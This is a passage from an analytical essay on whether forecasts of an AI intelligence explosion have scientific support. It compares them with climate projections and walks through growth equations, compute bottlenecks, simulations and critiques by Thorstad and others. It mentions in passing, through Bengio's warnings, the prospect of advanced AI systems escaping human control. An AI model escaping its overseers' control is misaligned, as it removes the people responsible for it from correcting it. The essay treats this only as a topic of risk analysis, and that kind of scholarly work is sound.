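This estimate also relies on extrapolation, because it assumes that feedbacks will stay as strong as they have been. Forster and colleagues expect them to change as the oceans warm in a different pattern. Allowing for this raises the central estimate to 2.7 or 3.5°C, depending on which evidence they use for the change. Scientists also have evidence from ancient climates and from year-to-year variations observed today. All the lines of evidence help to rule out a sensitivity below 1.5°C, but even together they can't rule out one above 5°C.

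Climate scientists make conditional projections. They estimate how much warming will follow if emissions take a certain path, so they don't have to predict how much coal people will burn. Carbon Brief's *The IPCC's sixth assessment report on climate science* describes the report's five main scenarios, in which warming by 2100 ranges from less than 1.5°C to more than 4°C. Much of that difference comes from what people do, not from uncertainty about the climate.

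### How past projections fared

Nobody can check a climate projection for 2100 yet, but people have been publishing projections since about 1970, and the old ones can now be checked. Hausfather and colleagues searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both future temperatures and the forcing behind them. They found 11 papers with 14 projections, and added one from each of the first three IPCC reports. They compared each of the 17 with observations from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended if that was sooner. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them included zero.

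Ten of the 17 projections passed on temperature alone, while four had too much warming and three too little. But a projection can fail because either its physics or its emissions assumptions were wrong. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues also compared warming per unit of forcing. On that measure, 14 of the 17 passed.

The best-known case is the middle scenario of James Hansen's 1988 projections, which he presented to the US Congress. It overestimated warming by about 54%. Much of the error came from the forcing, which Hansen projected to grow 27% faster than it did, mostly because he overestimated methane and the halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). The warming he projected per unit of forcing was consistent with observations.

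This correction is fair, even though it resembles the kind of rescue Popper complained about, in which people save a theory by blaming an auxiliary assumption. The modellers had published their assumed forcings in advance, and other people later estimated the real ones without using the models under test. The correction also counted against some projections, such as J. Murray Mitchell's from 1970, which passed the test on temperature but failed once Hausfather and colleagues allowed for forcing.

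They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both measures. The early projections were risky in Popper's sense, because in the 1970s people thought the world had been cooling for several decades. Extending that trend would have produced worse predictions.

The count of 14 out of 17 is limited evidence, because the projections are not 17 independent tests. Three come from the same Hansen model, and the periods overlap. The study also covers only global average temperature. Several of the 1970s models got temperatures about right partly by luck, because two mistakes partly cancelled. They left out the delay in warming caused by the oceans, so they warmed too much for a given forcing, and they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, so the forcing was too weak.

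### What such a success confirms

RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, announced the study and said it should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a model's match with observations can show that it is right for the right reasons.

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, meaning prove it true. The Earth is an open system, so modellers never know everything that affects it, and a model with cancelling errors may fit the data as well as a correct one. The three researchers accepted that a match with the data can partly confirm a model. The 1970s climate models are a good example of the problem of cancelling errors. Checking the warming per unit of forcing reduces this problem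 but doesn't remove it, because errors could also cancel within that ratio.

The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that people should try to confirm that a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, not that the whole model is true. Every climate model is false in some respects, if only in how it represents clouds, so no evidence could make it probable that all of it is true. On this view, Hausfather and colleagues' result is good evidence that models can project the global average temperature over a few decades, but much weaker evidence that they can project rainfall in one province. C2 concerns the global average, so it relies on the best-tested use of these models.

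David Stainforth and colleagues raised a different problem in 2007. Weather forecasters can check yesterday's forecast every day, but a climate model goes out of use long before anyone can check its projection for 2100. The model also describes conditions that nobody has observed with modern instruments. Stainforth and colleagues concluded that a good record is necessary but not sufficient for trusting such a model, and they warned against treating the spread of results from different models as a probability for the real world.

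C2 is an extrapolation of this kind. The world warmed by about 1°C over the period that the energy-balance estimate covers, and C2 concerns warming of 3°C or more. But scientists understand most of the physics that connects these two levels of warming, and they can study ancient climates that were warmer than today's. They also know which feedbacks are most likely to change as the world warms further. The record since 1970 supports C2 well as a statement about what would happen on a given path of emissions, but it gives less support to any exact figure.

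### The two cases side by side

Häggström's pairing is slightly uneven, because C2, the climate claim, depends on an emission scenario, while C1, the AI claim, is unconditional. The climate claim that matches C1 would be that the world will probably be 3°C warmer in 2100 whatever people do, and a climate scientist could reasonably decline to make it. The AI claim that matches C2 is the conditional form of the hypothesis.

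Even with that corrected, the cases differ a good deal:

| | Warming by 2100 | Intelligence explosion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Established laws | Thermal radiation, absorption by gases, humidity of warm air | None that fix the returns to research |
| Past analogues | Ancient climates, warming since the nineteenth century | Jumps in economic growth, the evolution of human intelligence |
| Independent lines of evidence | Four for climate sensitivity, in broad agreement | Several arguments, often from the same record of AI progress |
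| Scored predictions | 17 projections over periods of up to 40 years | None of an explosion itself, some of AI progress |
| Human choices | Mostly in the emissions | At nearly every step |

The lack of laws matters so much because of where each system stands relative to its threshold. Warming also feeds on itself. On the values above, each degree of warming brings feedbacks that add another 0.64 of a degree, which adds another 0.41, and so on, until the total levels off at about 2.8 times the original warming. In Yudkowsky's example of Fermi's pile, this corresponds to a k of 0.64. Forster and colleagues' very likely range for the combined feedbacks puts k between about 0.44 and 0.84. On their assessment, k stays below 1 throughout that range, so the loop dies out and scientists are uncertain only about how much it amplifies the warming.

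Tadepalli's range for the efficiency return in AI research includes values above and below the threshold for an explosion. The threshold works the same way even though the quantities differ. An error that would change a climate projection by a degree or two could, in AI research, change whether an explosion is predicted at all.

Karlsson made a simpler point about analogues in the comments on *No nonsense*. He wrote that temperatures like those projected for 2100 are clearly possible, since Swedes experience them at least once a year, but nobody has met the kind of intelligence that is supposed to exist after an explosion. A hot day in Sweden is poor evidence about the planet's average temperature, and ancient climates are a better example. His objection has more force against explosions that end in machines far beyond human ability than against Chan and colleagues' version, in which research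 merely goes many times faster, because people have at least seen research speed up.

Human choices affect both the climate and AI progress, but climate scientists can largely separate those choices from the physics. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whatever the reason for emitting it. In AI, companies and governments help determine the returns themselves by choosing how much research compute to buy and what to use it for. A forecaster can still make a conditional projection by specifying a path for compute and investment. But the response to that path consists of further human decisions, which physical laws do little to constrain.

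Karlsson later rejected the comparison on Debunking Denialism, calling it "extremely vulgar" because climate science has so much more evidence. He thought a better comparison was with religious apologists who predict that the world will end within our lifetime. He also said that Häggström admits the comparison is false. Häggström had conceded only that C2 stands on "incomparably firmer ground" than C1, and his argument didn't need the two to have equal support.

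The apologists are a poor comparison too, unless they deduce their dates from premises that other people can measure. But Karlsson is right that the scientific standing of C2 doesn't transfer to C1. Climate scientists had premises, wrote out the derivation and then tested the result. Häggström showed only that somebody might do the same for an intelligence explosion.

Sumpter replied to Häggström in the comments that climate science was ahead because it had more data, and not mainly because people had had more time to think. Climate scientists in the 1970s had hardly any data on warming caused by carbon dioxide, but their projections still did well because they could reason from established physics, which suggests that Sumpter was only partly right. Häggström was right that deduction can get ahead of direct observation. But the deduction worked in this case because the laws it used had passed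 many tests elsewhere, and theorists of an intelligence explosion have no such laws to reason from.

### Do forecasts about AI have a theory behind them?

Some AI researchers have said that such forecasts have no scientific basis. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wrote this in a blog post, *Superintelligence* (2022), in reply to newspaper claims that AI could surpass the human brain by 2029. He pointed out that research can stall for a long time or leap ahead after a breakthrough. He thought more precise predictions deserved more suspicion, and compared people who name a date for superintelligence to Nostradamus. He was confident that people could build machines smarter than themselves, but far from certain that such machines could be vastly smarter.

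In 2023 Bengio said that human-level AI might be years or a couple of decades away, much sooner than he had once expected. He also signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs, and he has continued to warn that advanced systems could escape human control. His 2022 post is therefore a record of what a leading researcher thought before the recent advances, and people shouldn't quote it as his present view. His change of mind doesn't refute the post's argument, however, because an expert can come to expect something sooner without having a theory that predicts it.

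The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the argument about theory in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They were writing about the chance that AI causes human extinction, but their argument covers forecasts of any unprecedented event. In their account, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by reasoning inductively from similar past events, deducing it from a model of how the world works, or offering a personal judgement.

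They think induction can't estimate the risk of extinction from AI because nothing similar has happened. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of other drivers, but nobody has data on other civilisations that built superintelligent machines. Deduction needs a theory. In their example of a successful deduction, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do this because he has worked out what the man is looking for and how he is looking for it, leaving only one unknown.

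Their exception among risks to human survival is the impact of a large asteroid. Nobody has observed an impact big enough to threaten civilisation, but the estimate goes in steps:

1. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts, and these show how frequency falls as the energy of the impact rises.
2. Extending this relationship gives the frequency of impacts larger than any that people have seen.
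3. Data from nuclear tests and some physics give the energy that would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world.
4. The frequency of impacts above that energy is the risk.

The second step has the same form as the terrorism estimate that titotal criticised. It is safer here because asteroids are a purely physical system, whereas terrorists and governments change their plans.

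Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it. They mention forecasts that assume a human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, and that also rely on assumptions about how much computation a brain does. They consider these assumptions far more tenuous than those about asteroids, and note that they don't address whether people would lose control of such an AI.

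That leaves personal judgement, and estimates based on it vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong track records. The 75th percentile of the experts' estimates was at least 100 times the 25th percentile of the forecasters'.

Track records can't settle such disagreements when the risks are very small. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. Showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

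This last argument applies less to the intelligence explosion, because most estimates of its probability are well above 1%, but the demand for a theory applies fully. Narayanan and Kapoor demand too much, though, if they mean that only purely physical systems qualify. The climate of 2100 also depends on human behaviour, which scientists handle by making projections conditional on emissions. Models of AI research could become useful in the same way if researchers found relationships that held across different companies and periods. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that the situation could change in theory, though they don't expect it to.

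They also do not claim that such forecasting is unscientific. They have "no objection to AI x-risk forecasting as an academic activity", and they write that forecasts may help companies. They object to governments using the numbers, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. In terms of our four questions, this is an argument about what to do, supported by a judgement that the evidence is weak.

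Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader replied beneath their essay, asking how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They had partly anticipated this objection in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That may be a good rule for governments, but it isn't evidence that restrictions would increase the risk. Anyone who calls a risk negligible is also estimating a probability, only more vaguely.

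A second reader's comment contrasts AI with climate change. Judging what a policy achieves requires a baseline, meaning what would happen without the policy. For climate change the baseline is fairly clear, because people would have no reason to care about their own emissions without an incentive to cut them. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them. The reader concluded that probabilities of AI catastrophe are therefore useless. That goes too far, because a forecaster can specify a baseline, such as no new laws, even if it is less natural than the one for climate change.

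### Separating ignorance from chance

Another response is to keep making estimates without reducing them to a single number, as Lohn (2026) proposes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. His example is a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

- How strong is the evidence that the next roll will be a star? We know of one star among six sides, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
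- How far is a star still possible, given the evidence against it? Two sides are certainly blank, so the answer is 4/6. This is Plausibility.
- How probable is a star? One of the three sides we have seen has a star, so a reasonable guess is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. If we saw every side of the die, all three answers would be the same. Lohn writes such an assessment as three numbers that add up to 1, for the evidence in favour, the evidence against and ignorance. For the die they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

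People can give the same probability while knowing very different amounts. Lohn considers a group that put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%. He breaks such an estimate into three numbers, for the evidence in favour, the evidence against, and how much is unknown. The group might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], in which case they are claiming complete knowledge and a good deal of evidence against extinction. Or they might mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], in which case they are claiming to know almost nothing. Two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could agree about the evidence in favour and differ only about the evidence against and how much they don't know. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against.

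The two questions are sensible, but the arithmetic is less convincing. Lohn turns the three numbers into a probability by leaving out ignorance and dividing the evidence in favour by the total evidence, so 0.001 in favour and 0.003 against become 25%. Someone who knows that little has no good reason to choose 25% over 5% or 60%, so reporting the whole range seems better.

Lohn points out that different rules for combining experts' estimates can give very different answers. In one of his examples, two experts put the evidence for a catastrophe at 15% and 20% and claim no ignorance. One standard rule gives a combined Plausibility of about 4%. Another gives 32% because it treats the experts' disagreement as a sign of ignorance. He also accepts that experts would still be guessing. Nobody knows whether they would guess these quantities better than they guess probabilities.

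Climate scientists already report how probable a range is separately from how good the evidence for it is. Forster and colleagues, for example, give a very likely range of 2 to 5°C for climate sensitivity, with high confidence in the lower limit and only medium confidence in the upper one. A forecaster who gives an intelligence explosion a probability of 30% could also rate the evidence for that estimate, and would probably have to report low confidence.

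## From what premises is an intelligence explosion derived?

Forecasters have to say what an intelligence explosion follows from before they can rate the evidence for it. Häggström listed three kinds of data on his blog in 2013 and again in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*: Moore's law, the existence of intelligent life and research on human biases. In his Debunking Denialism posts about the book, Karlsson objected that none of these implies an explosion.

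He was right, but a premise doesn't have to imply the conclusion by itself. People exist, so physics allows some arrangements of matter to think. Basic physics rules out the two-ton rats in Karlsson's analogy, but nobody knows of a similar reason why machines couldn't do AI research. Moore's law shows that computing became much cheaper for decades. The research on biases is about the people who make forecasts, so it adds nothing to a derivation. The derivation still needs a premise about whether better AI makes further improvements come faster or slower.

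### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky's central question in 2013 was how much additional ability an AI system would gain by using its abilities to improve AI. He sketched three possible answers, using the neutron multiplication factor (k) of a nuclear pile as a metaphor.

If k is below 1, the process dies out. For many problems in computer science, steady gains in performance require exponentially more computing, so returns might grow only with the logarithm of the work. An AI that invested a million units of work would then gain about 14 units, which would add almost nothing to its next investment.

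If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up growth gradually. The world economy, full of clever people who reinvest what they gain, has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Machines would take over more of the work as they became cheaper, and Robin Hanson predicted that the economy might come to double in anywhere from a month to a year.

If k is well above 1, there is an explosion. Yudkowsky's argument for an explosion starts from evolution, which did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from science to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could improve its own hardware and algorithms.

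These arguments extrapolate from search problems, economies and evolution, and none uses measurements of AI research. Yudkowsky favoured the explosion hypothesis, but he wanted people on every side to write down their assumed returns as curves. Researchers have since done this with an equation from economics.

### The growth condition

Let A be the quality of AI software, for example the amount of useful work an AI system does per unit of computing power, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Chan and colleagues use the following equation, here with R for effort:

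dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The number λ measures how much extra research effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β) × R^λ.
2. Doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and doubling A divides it by 2^β.
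3. Suppose R doubles once and then stays constant. Progress speeds up at first, but slows again as A rises. It is back at its old rate once A has doubled λ/β times. This ratio is r, the returns to research.
4. Now let AI systems do all the research. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R = kA for some constant k.
5. Substituting this into the growth rate gives k^λ × A^(λ−β).
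6. The growth rate therefore rises with A only if λ is greater than β, which means that r is greater than 1.

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results for β = 1.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Length of a doubling after ten doublings, compared with the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | a quarter |
| 1.0 | 1 | the same |
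| 0.8 | 1.15 | four times |

Small differences in r therefore matter a lot if the process runs for long enough. Chan and colleagues work through a faster case, with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, so what is now a year's progress takes about five weeks. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to reconcile with the usual view that researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

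Step 4 is the least secure. It is nearly true by definition if better software only lets more copies of the same AI run. But software can also improve by making each AI more capable, and then the argument requires a judgment about how many ordinary researchers a better AI is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, and call this assumption potentially questionable.

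Extra copies of an AI might be worth less than extra people. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought also assume proportionality in a paper announced in *Rebooting the Singularity*. A commenter objected that different researchers bring their own ideas, training and background, whereas copies of an AI are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied with an imaginary engineer called Ava. Copies of Ava could retrain and work on different problems, and each would be as good as the original. A company that keeps hiring people, by contrast, has to accept less able ones. The commenter agreed that a few copies of Ava would help roughly in proportion to their number, but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company staffed entirely by Avas would share her blind spots.

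Kirk-Giannini's reply is persuasive for the first few copies, but an explosion would involve far more. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AIs need about as much computing power as today's systems. They base this on computing capacity and the amount of text that models produce in a working day. Shared blind spots would lower λ in the equation, so a value estimated from human researchers might be too high for a workforce of copies.

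The equation also leaves out the period before AI can do everything. Tadepalli models this period by dividing research into tasks that are all necessary, some of which only people can do. The share of human-only tasks shrinks as the technology improves. If it shrinks slowly, the remaining human work delays the rest, however cheap AI researchers become.

### What the infinite limit means

With r = 1.2 and β = 1, infinitely many doublings together take less than eight times as long as the first one. If the first doubling took six months, A would reach infinity in under four years.

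No researcher seems to expect this to happen literally. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware can only run so fast, so r must eventually fall below 1. Economists have tested equations of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such a model can still be useful over a limited range. An exponential formula, for example, describes the growth of bacteria in a dish well until they run short of food.

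Ord also shows that infinite growth requires more than r above 1. AI improves in rounds, because someone has to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build the next one. He calls the length of a round the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, and A stays finite no matter how much each round adds. In an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but only because the rounds shrink towards zero.

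Fermi's pile shows how much the length of a round can matter. According to Yudkowsky, about 0.6% of its neutrons were released late, when short-lived fission products decayed. The pile needed these neutrons to keep going, so its neutron level took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

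Training runs for leading AI systems can take three months or more, although developers can improve a system in other ways between runs. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up while rounds of improvement get shorter, continue at a fast exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and then level off. This would still be an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition if the exponential phase were fast enough.

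The equation treats r as a constant, but its value may change as AI improves. Ord therefore regards a value above the threshold today as evidence for an explosion and a value below it as evidence against one, but thinks neither could settle the question.

### Adding research compute

AI researchers also have to run experiments, which use computers. A common way to include this is the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which labour L and research compute C jointly produce research effort:

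R = L^(1−ε) × C^ε

The exponent ε is the share of compute in research. If compute stays fixed while labour doubles, R rises only by a factor of 2^(1−ε). Since L is proportional to A, the growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ(1−ε)−β), and it rises only if

(1−ε) × r > 1

If the compute share ε is 2/3, r must exceed 3 for an explosion, because labour has to double three times, to eight times its old level, for research effort to double once. If r = 2, β = 1 and research needed only labour, each doubling of A would take half as long as the last. With ε at 2/3, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last, and the explosion would die out.

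The Cobb-Douglas formula optimistically assumes that enough labour can always make up for a lack of compute. Economists use a more general formula, in which a number ρ represents how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is 0, this formula reduces to Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is positive, labour replaces compute so well that research effort eventually grows in proportion to labour, and the condition is again r > 1.

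If ρ is negative, fixed compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows as research effort nears the limit, and no value of r can sustain an explosion. There may still be a large burst of progress first. Davidson calculates how fast progress could get in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, assuming that labour and compute matter equally today. The maximum is twice the current pace at ρ = −1, about 6 times at −0.4, 32 times at −0.2 and 1,024 times at −0.1.

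The research group Epoch used a figure from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that an explosion would end before software became ten times more efficient. Davidson gives several reasons to distrust this conclusion. Such estimates usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, but an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And firms can reorganise their factories around a new mix of labour and machines, so the long-run value of ρ is probably closer to 0.

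A commenter on Davidson's essay found a deeper problem. Suppose the only person working on AI were Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee but has all of today's computers. Bob could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligences would make progress only about four times faster than he does. Real AI companies already make progress much more than four times faster than Bob would. The ceiling therefore depends on the starting point as well as on ρ, and nobody has shown that labour and compute are in balance today.

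Much of the disagreement is about how large experiments need to be. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same computers. Both inputs then grow with A, and fixed compute matters much less. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which keep getting bigger. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute over the past ten years, so the number of such experiments that anyone could run has fallen, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This is a good argument against a strict need for full-size experiments, though growth in the number of researchers over the same period may have hidden some of the effect. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), got opposite answers about substitution from two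 models that differed on this point.

Davidson thought ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gave a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute would increase 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

### A simulation as a deduction

Davidson and Houlden combine most of these premises in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when AI has fully automated AI research, with each human researcher replaced by 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. It holds compute fixed and assumes that nobody pauses the process for safety or legal reasons.

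The main inputs are:

- **Initial speed-up.** Software progress at once becomes 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. This comes partly from asking five AI researchers, whose answers for overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.
- **Returns to research.** r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The authors have already reduced it to allow for fixed compute, so the threshold here is 1.
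- **Distance to the limits.** Software can become between a million and 10 million billion times more efficient before it hits a ceiling. r falls by an equal amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

The computer draws values from these ranges many times and calculates the result each time. In about 60% of the draws, more than three years of AI progress fit into less than one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years do.

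Each run is a deduction from its inputs, and the percentages follow from the ranges that Davidson and Houlden chose. They report a probability of about 60% that progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump, at least for a while. Their range for r already implies roughly this figure, because 58% of it lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they use. The simulation therefore adds no evidence that r is above 1.

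The headline result also depends less on the feedback loop than it may seem to, because a single large jump in the pace of software progress can meet the criterion of three years of AI progress in one year. The paper assumes that software has recently supplied half of AI progress, so three years of overall progress equal six years of software progress. An initial speed-up of six times would deliver that in a year even if the pace never rose again. Under the paper's range for the initial speed-up, the chance of one that large is about 60%. Whether growth then slows or accelerates still changes the outcome of individual runs.

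The ten-year result is a better guide to the explosive part. Davidson and Houlden say it requires both a distant ceiling and returns that stay high until software gets close to that ceiling. They say their results depend heavily on guesswork, especially about the ceiling, and they have little confidence in the specific numbers. Their figures assume that full automation has already happened, so anyone who wants an overall probability has to allow for the chance that it won't.

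### Which premises have evidence?

The table lists the premises of a long intelligence explosion driven by software alone. A premise is "measured" if people have directly observed what it describes, "estimated" if they have inferred it from data using a model, and "assumed" if it rests mainly on judgement or extrapolation.

| Premise | Status | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems do part of AI research | Measured | AI companies' records of their own work |
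| AI systems will do all of it | Assumed | Extrapolation from recent trends |
| Progress follows the growth equation | Assumed | Its record in slow-growing economies |
| Research labour rises in proportion to A | Assumed | Plausible for extra copies, a guess for more capable systems |
| r is above the threshold | Estimated | Past AI progress, in years when compute also grew quickly |
| Labour can replace research compute well enough | Estimated | Limited data, with conflicting results |
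| r stays above the threshold for many doublings | Assumed | Guesses about how far software can improve |
| Rounds of improvement can become much shorter | Assumed | Possible ways around long training runs |
| A lack of training data doesn't stop the loop | Assumed | Success with self-generated data in mathematics and coding |

Doubts about these premises add up, as in Adams's rule, though several premises could fail together, which would make the combined doubt smaller than the sum. A short burst needs fewer of these premises. For example, r would have to stay high for only a few doublings, and AI might not have to do all the research.

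The premise about data may hold in some fields and fail in others. An AI can write a program, run it and learn from the result within minutes. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. An explosion in AI research could therefore produce systems that are superb at programming but much less capable in a laboratory.

### Thorstad's objections

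Thorstad argues against a version of the hypothesis in which intelligence growth accelerates for a long time. He thinks this is an extraordinary claim, which starts with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence. In a model by Nick Bostrom, for instance, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of world population. The population had been growing faster than exponentially, and continued growth of that kind would have made it infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

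He also argues that good ideas get harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more on that research.

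The growth equation already includes this effect as β. Ideas can get harder to find while r stays above 1, as happened with chips. To keep Moore's law going, research effort had to rise about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in the same period, which gives an r of about 5. This isn't an estimate for AI software, and Chan and colleagues note that such figures count spending on equipment as well as labour, which makes r higher. But the example shows that a large fall in research productivity isn't enough to rule out an explosion.

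Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the rest stays the same, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. This limit has the same form as the ceiling from fixed compute. It counts heavily against the claim that machines will become thousands of times more intelligent within months, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a year of progress into about five weeks. Neither his point about physical limits nor Karlsson's about exponential trends shows how far away the limits are.

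His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. Computing power for chess programs has grown exponentially, while their ratings have risen only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Ord explains why the chess example is weaker than it looks. A chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, and strength determines the odds of winning. If the rating rises in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore rise exponentially. Both descriptions are accurate, so whether the improvement is "linear" depends on the choice of scale. The transistor example is harder to dismiss, because it bears on step 4 of the derivation. The claim that research effort rises in proportion to software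 quality needs a scale on which it is true. Counting copies of an AI provides such a scale, but measuring how clever each copy is does not.

Thorstad also examines the case for the hypothesis. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who invented nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very start of the field, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right, and later work doesn't rely on Chalmers's example.

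In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply that a weak version of the hypothesis has much better support than the strong one and would be nearly as worrying for safety. Thorstad does not rule this out, and writes in a footnote that some weaker economic claims are highly contentious but deserve serious consideration. His criticism is therefore much stronger against Good's picture of machines that far surpass human intelligence than against the idea of a few years of very fast progress.

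### Is belief in an explosion a matter of faith?

In 2012 Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors compared belief in the Singularity, by which they meant the arrival of machines far more intelligent than people, with belief in miracles. Both beliefs concern events that are important, unseen and distant in time. They argued that believers in the Singularity had neither an empirical argument for it nor a rationalist one, which would deduce it from premises that are certain. They called these believers fideists, people who rely on faith instead of reasons, but did not claim that the Singularity won't come.

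In criticizing the deduction, they mainly questioned Chalmers's first premise, that people will eventually build machines as intelligent as themselves unless something prevents it. They pointed out that human minds might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can. If so, AI that runs on ordinary computers could never match people. Nobody can rule this out with certainty, so the premise isn't certain.

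That is correct but shows little. In a published reply, Michael Anissimov wrote that cognitive science gives no reason to think the brain does anything beyond ordinary computation. More importantly, an uncertain premise can still be probable, in which case it gives its conclusion some support. Almost every forecast would fail a test that demands certainty, including the projection of 3°C of warming, because the effect of clouds is uncertain.

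The complaint about empirical evidence was fairer in 2012, when nobody had estimated the returns to AI research. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who had popularised the idea of the Singularity, conceded in another reply that planned observations and experiments are rarely possible for questions about future technology. He proposed working with several scenarios instead and watching for signs favouring one of them. Bringsjord and his co-authors had themselves suggested such a sign, a machine that could write a program from a simple function in mathematical notation. AI systems now do this routinely, and by May 2026 they were writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, according to Chan and colleagues.

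## What have tests of those premises and of related forecasts shown?

Whether better AI makes further improvements come faster depends largely on the returns to research, r, and on how well labour can replace research compute. The share of code that AI systems write doesn't show whether this is happening. Researchers have estimated both factors from past records, and in 2026 AI companies published more about how much AI speeds up their own work.

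### Estimates of r from whole fields

Researchers estimate r for AI software as they do for computer chips, by comparing how fast the software has improved with how fast the effort to improve it has grown.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected several estimates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered image recognition the most relevant field. From 2012 to 2022, the computing needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with the growing number of researchers in the field and got an r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Other fields gave quite different values:

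| Field | Central estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimisation problem | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms of all kinds | about 4 |

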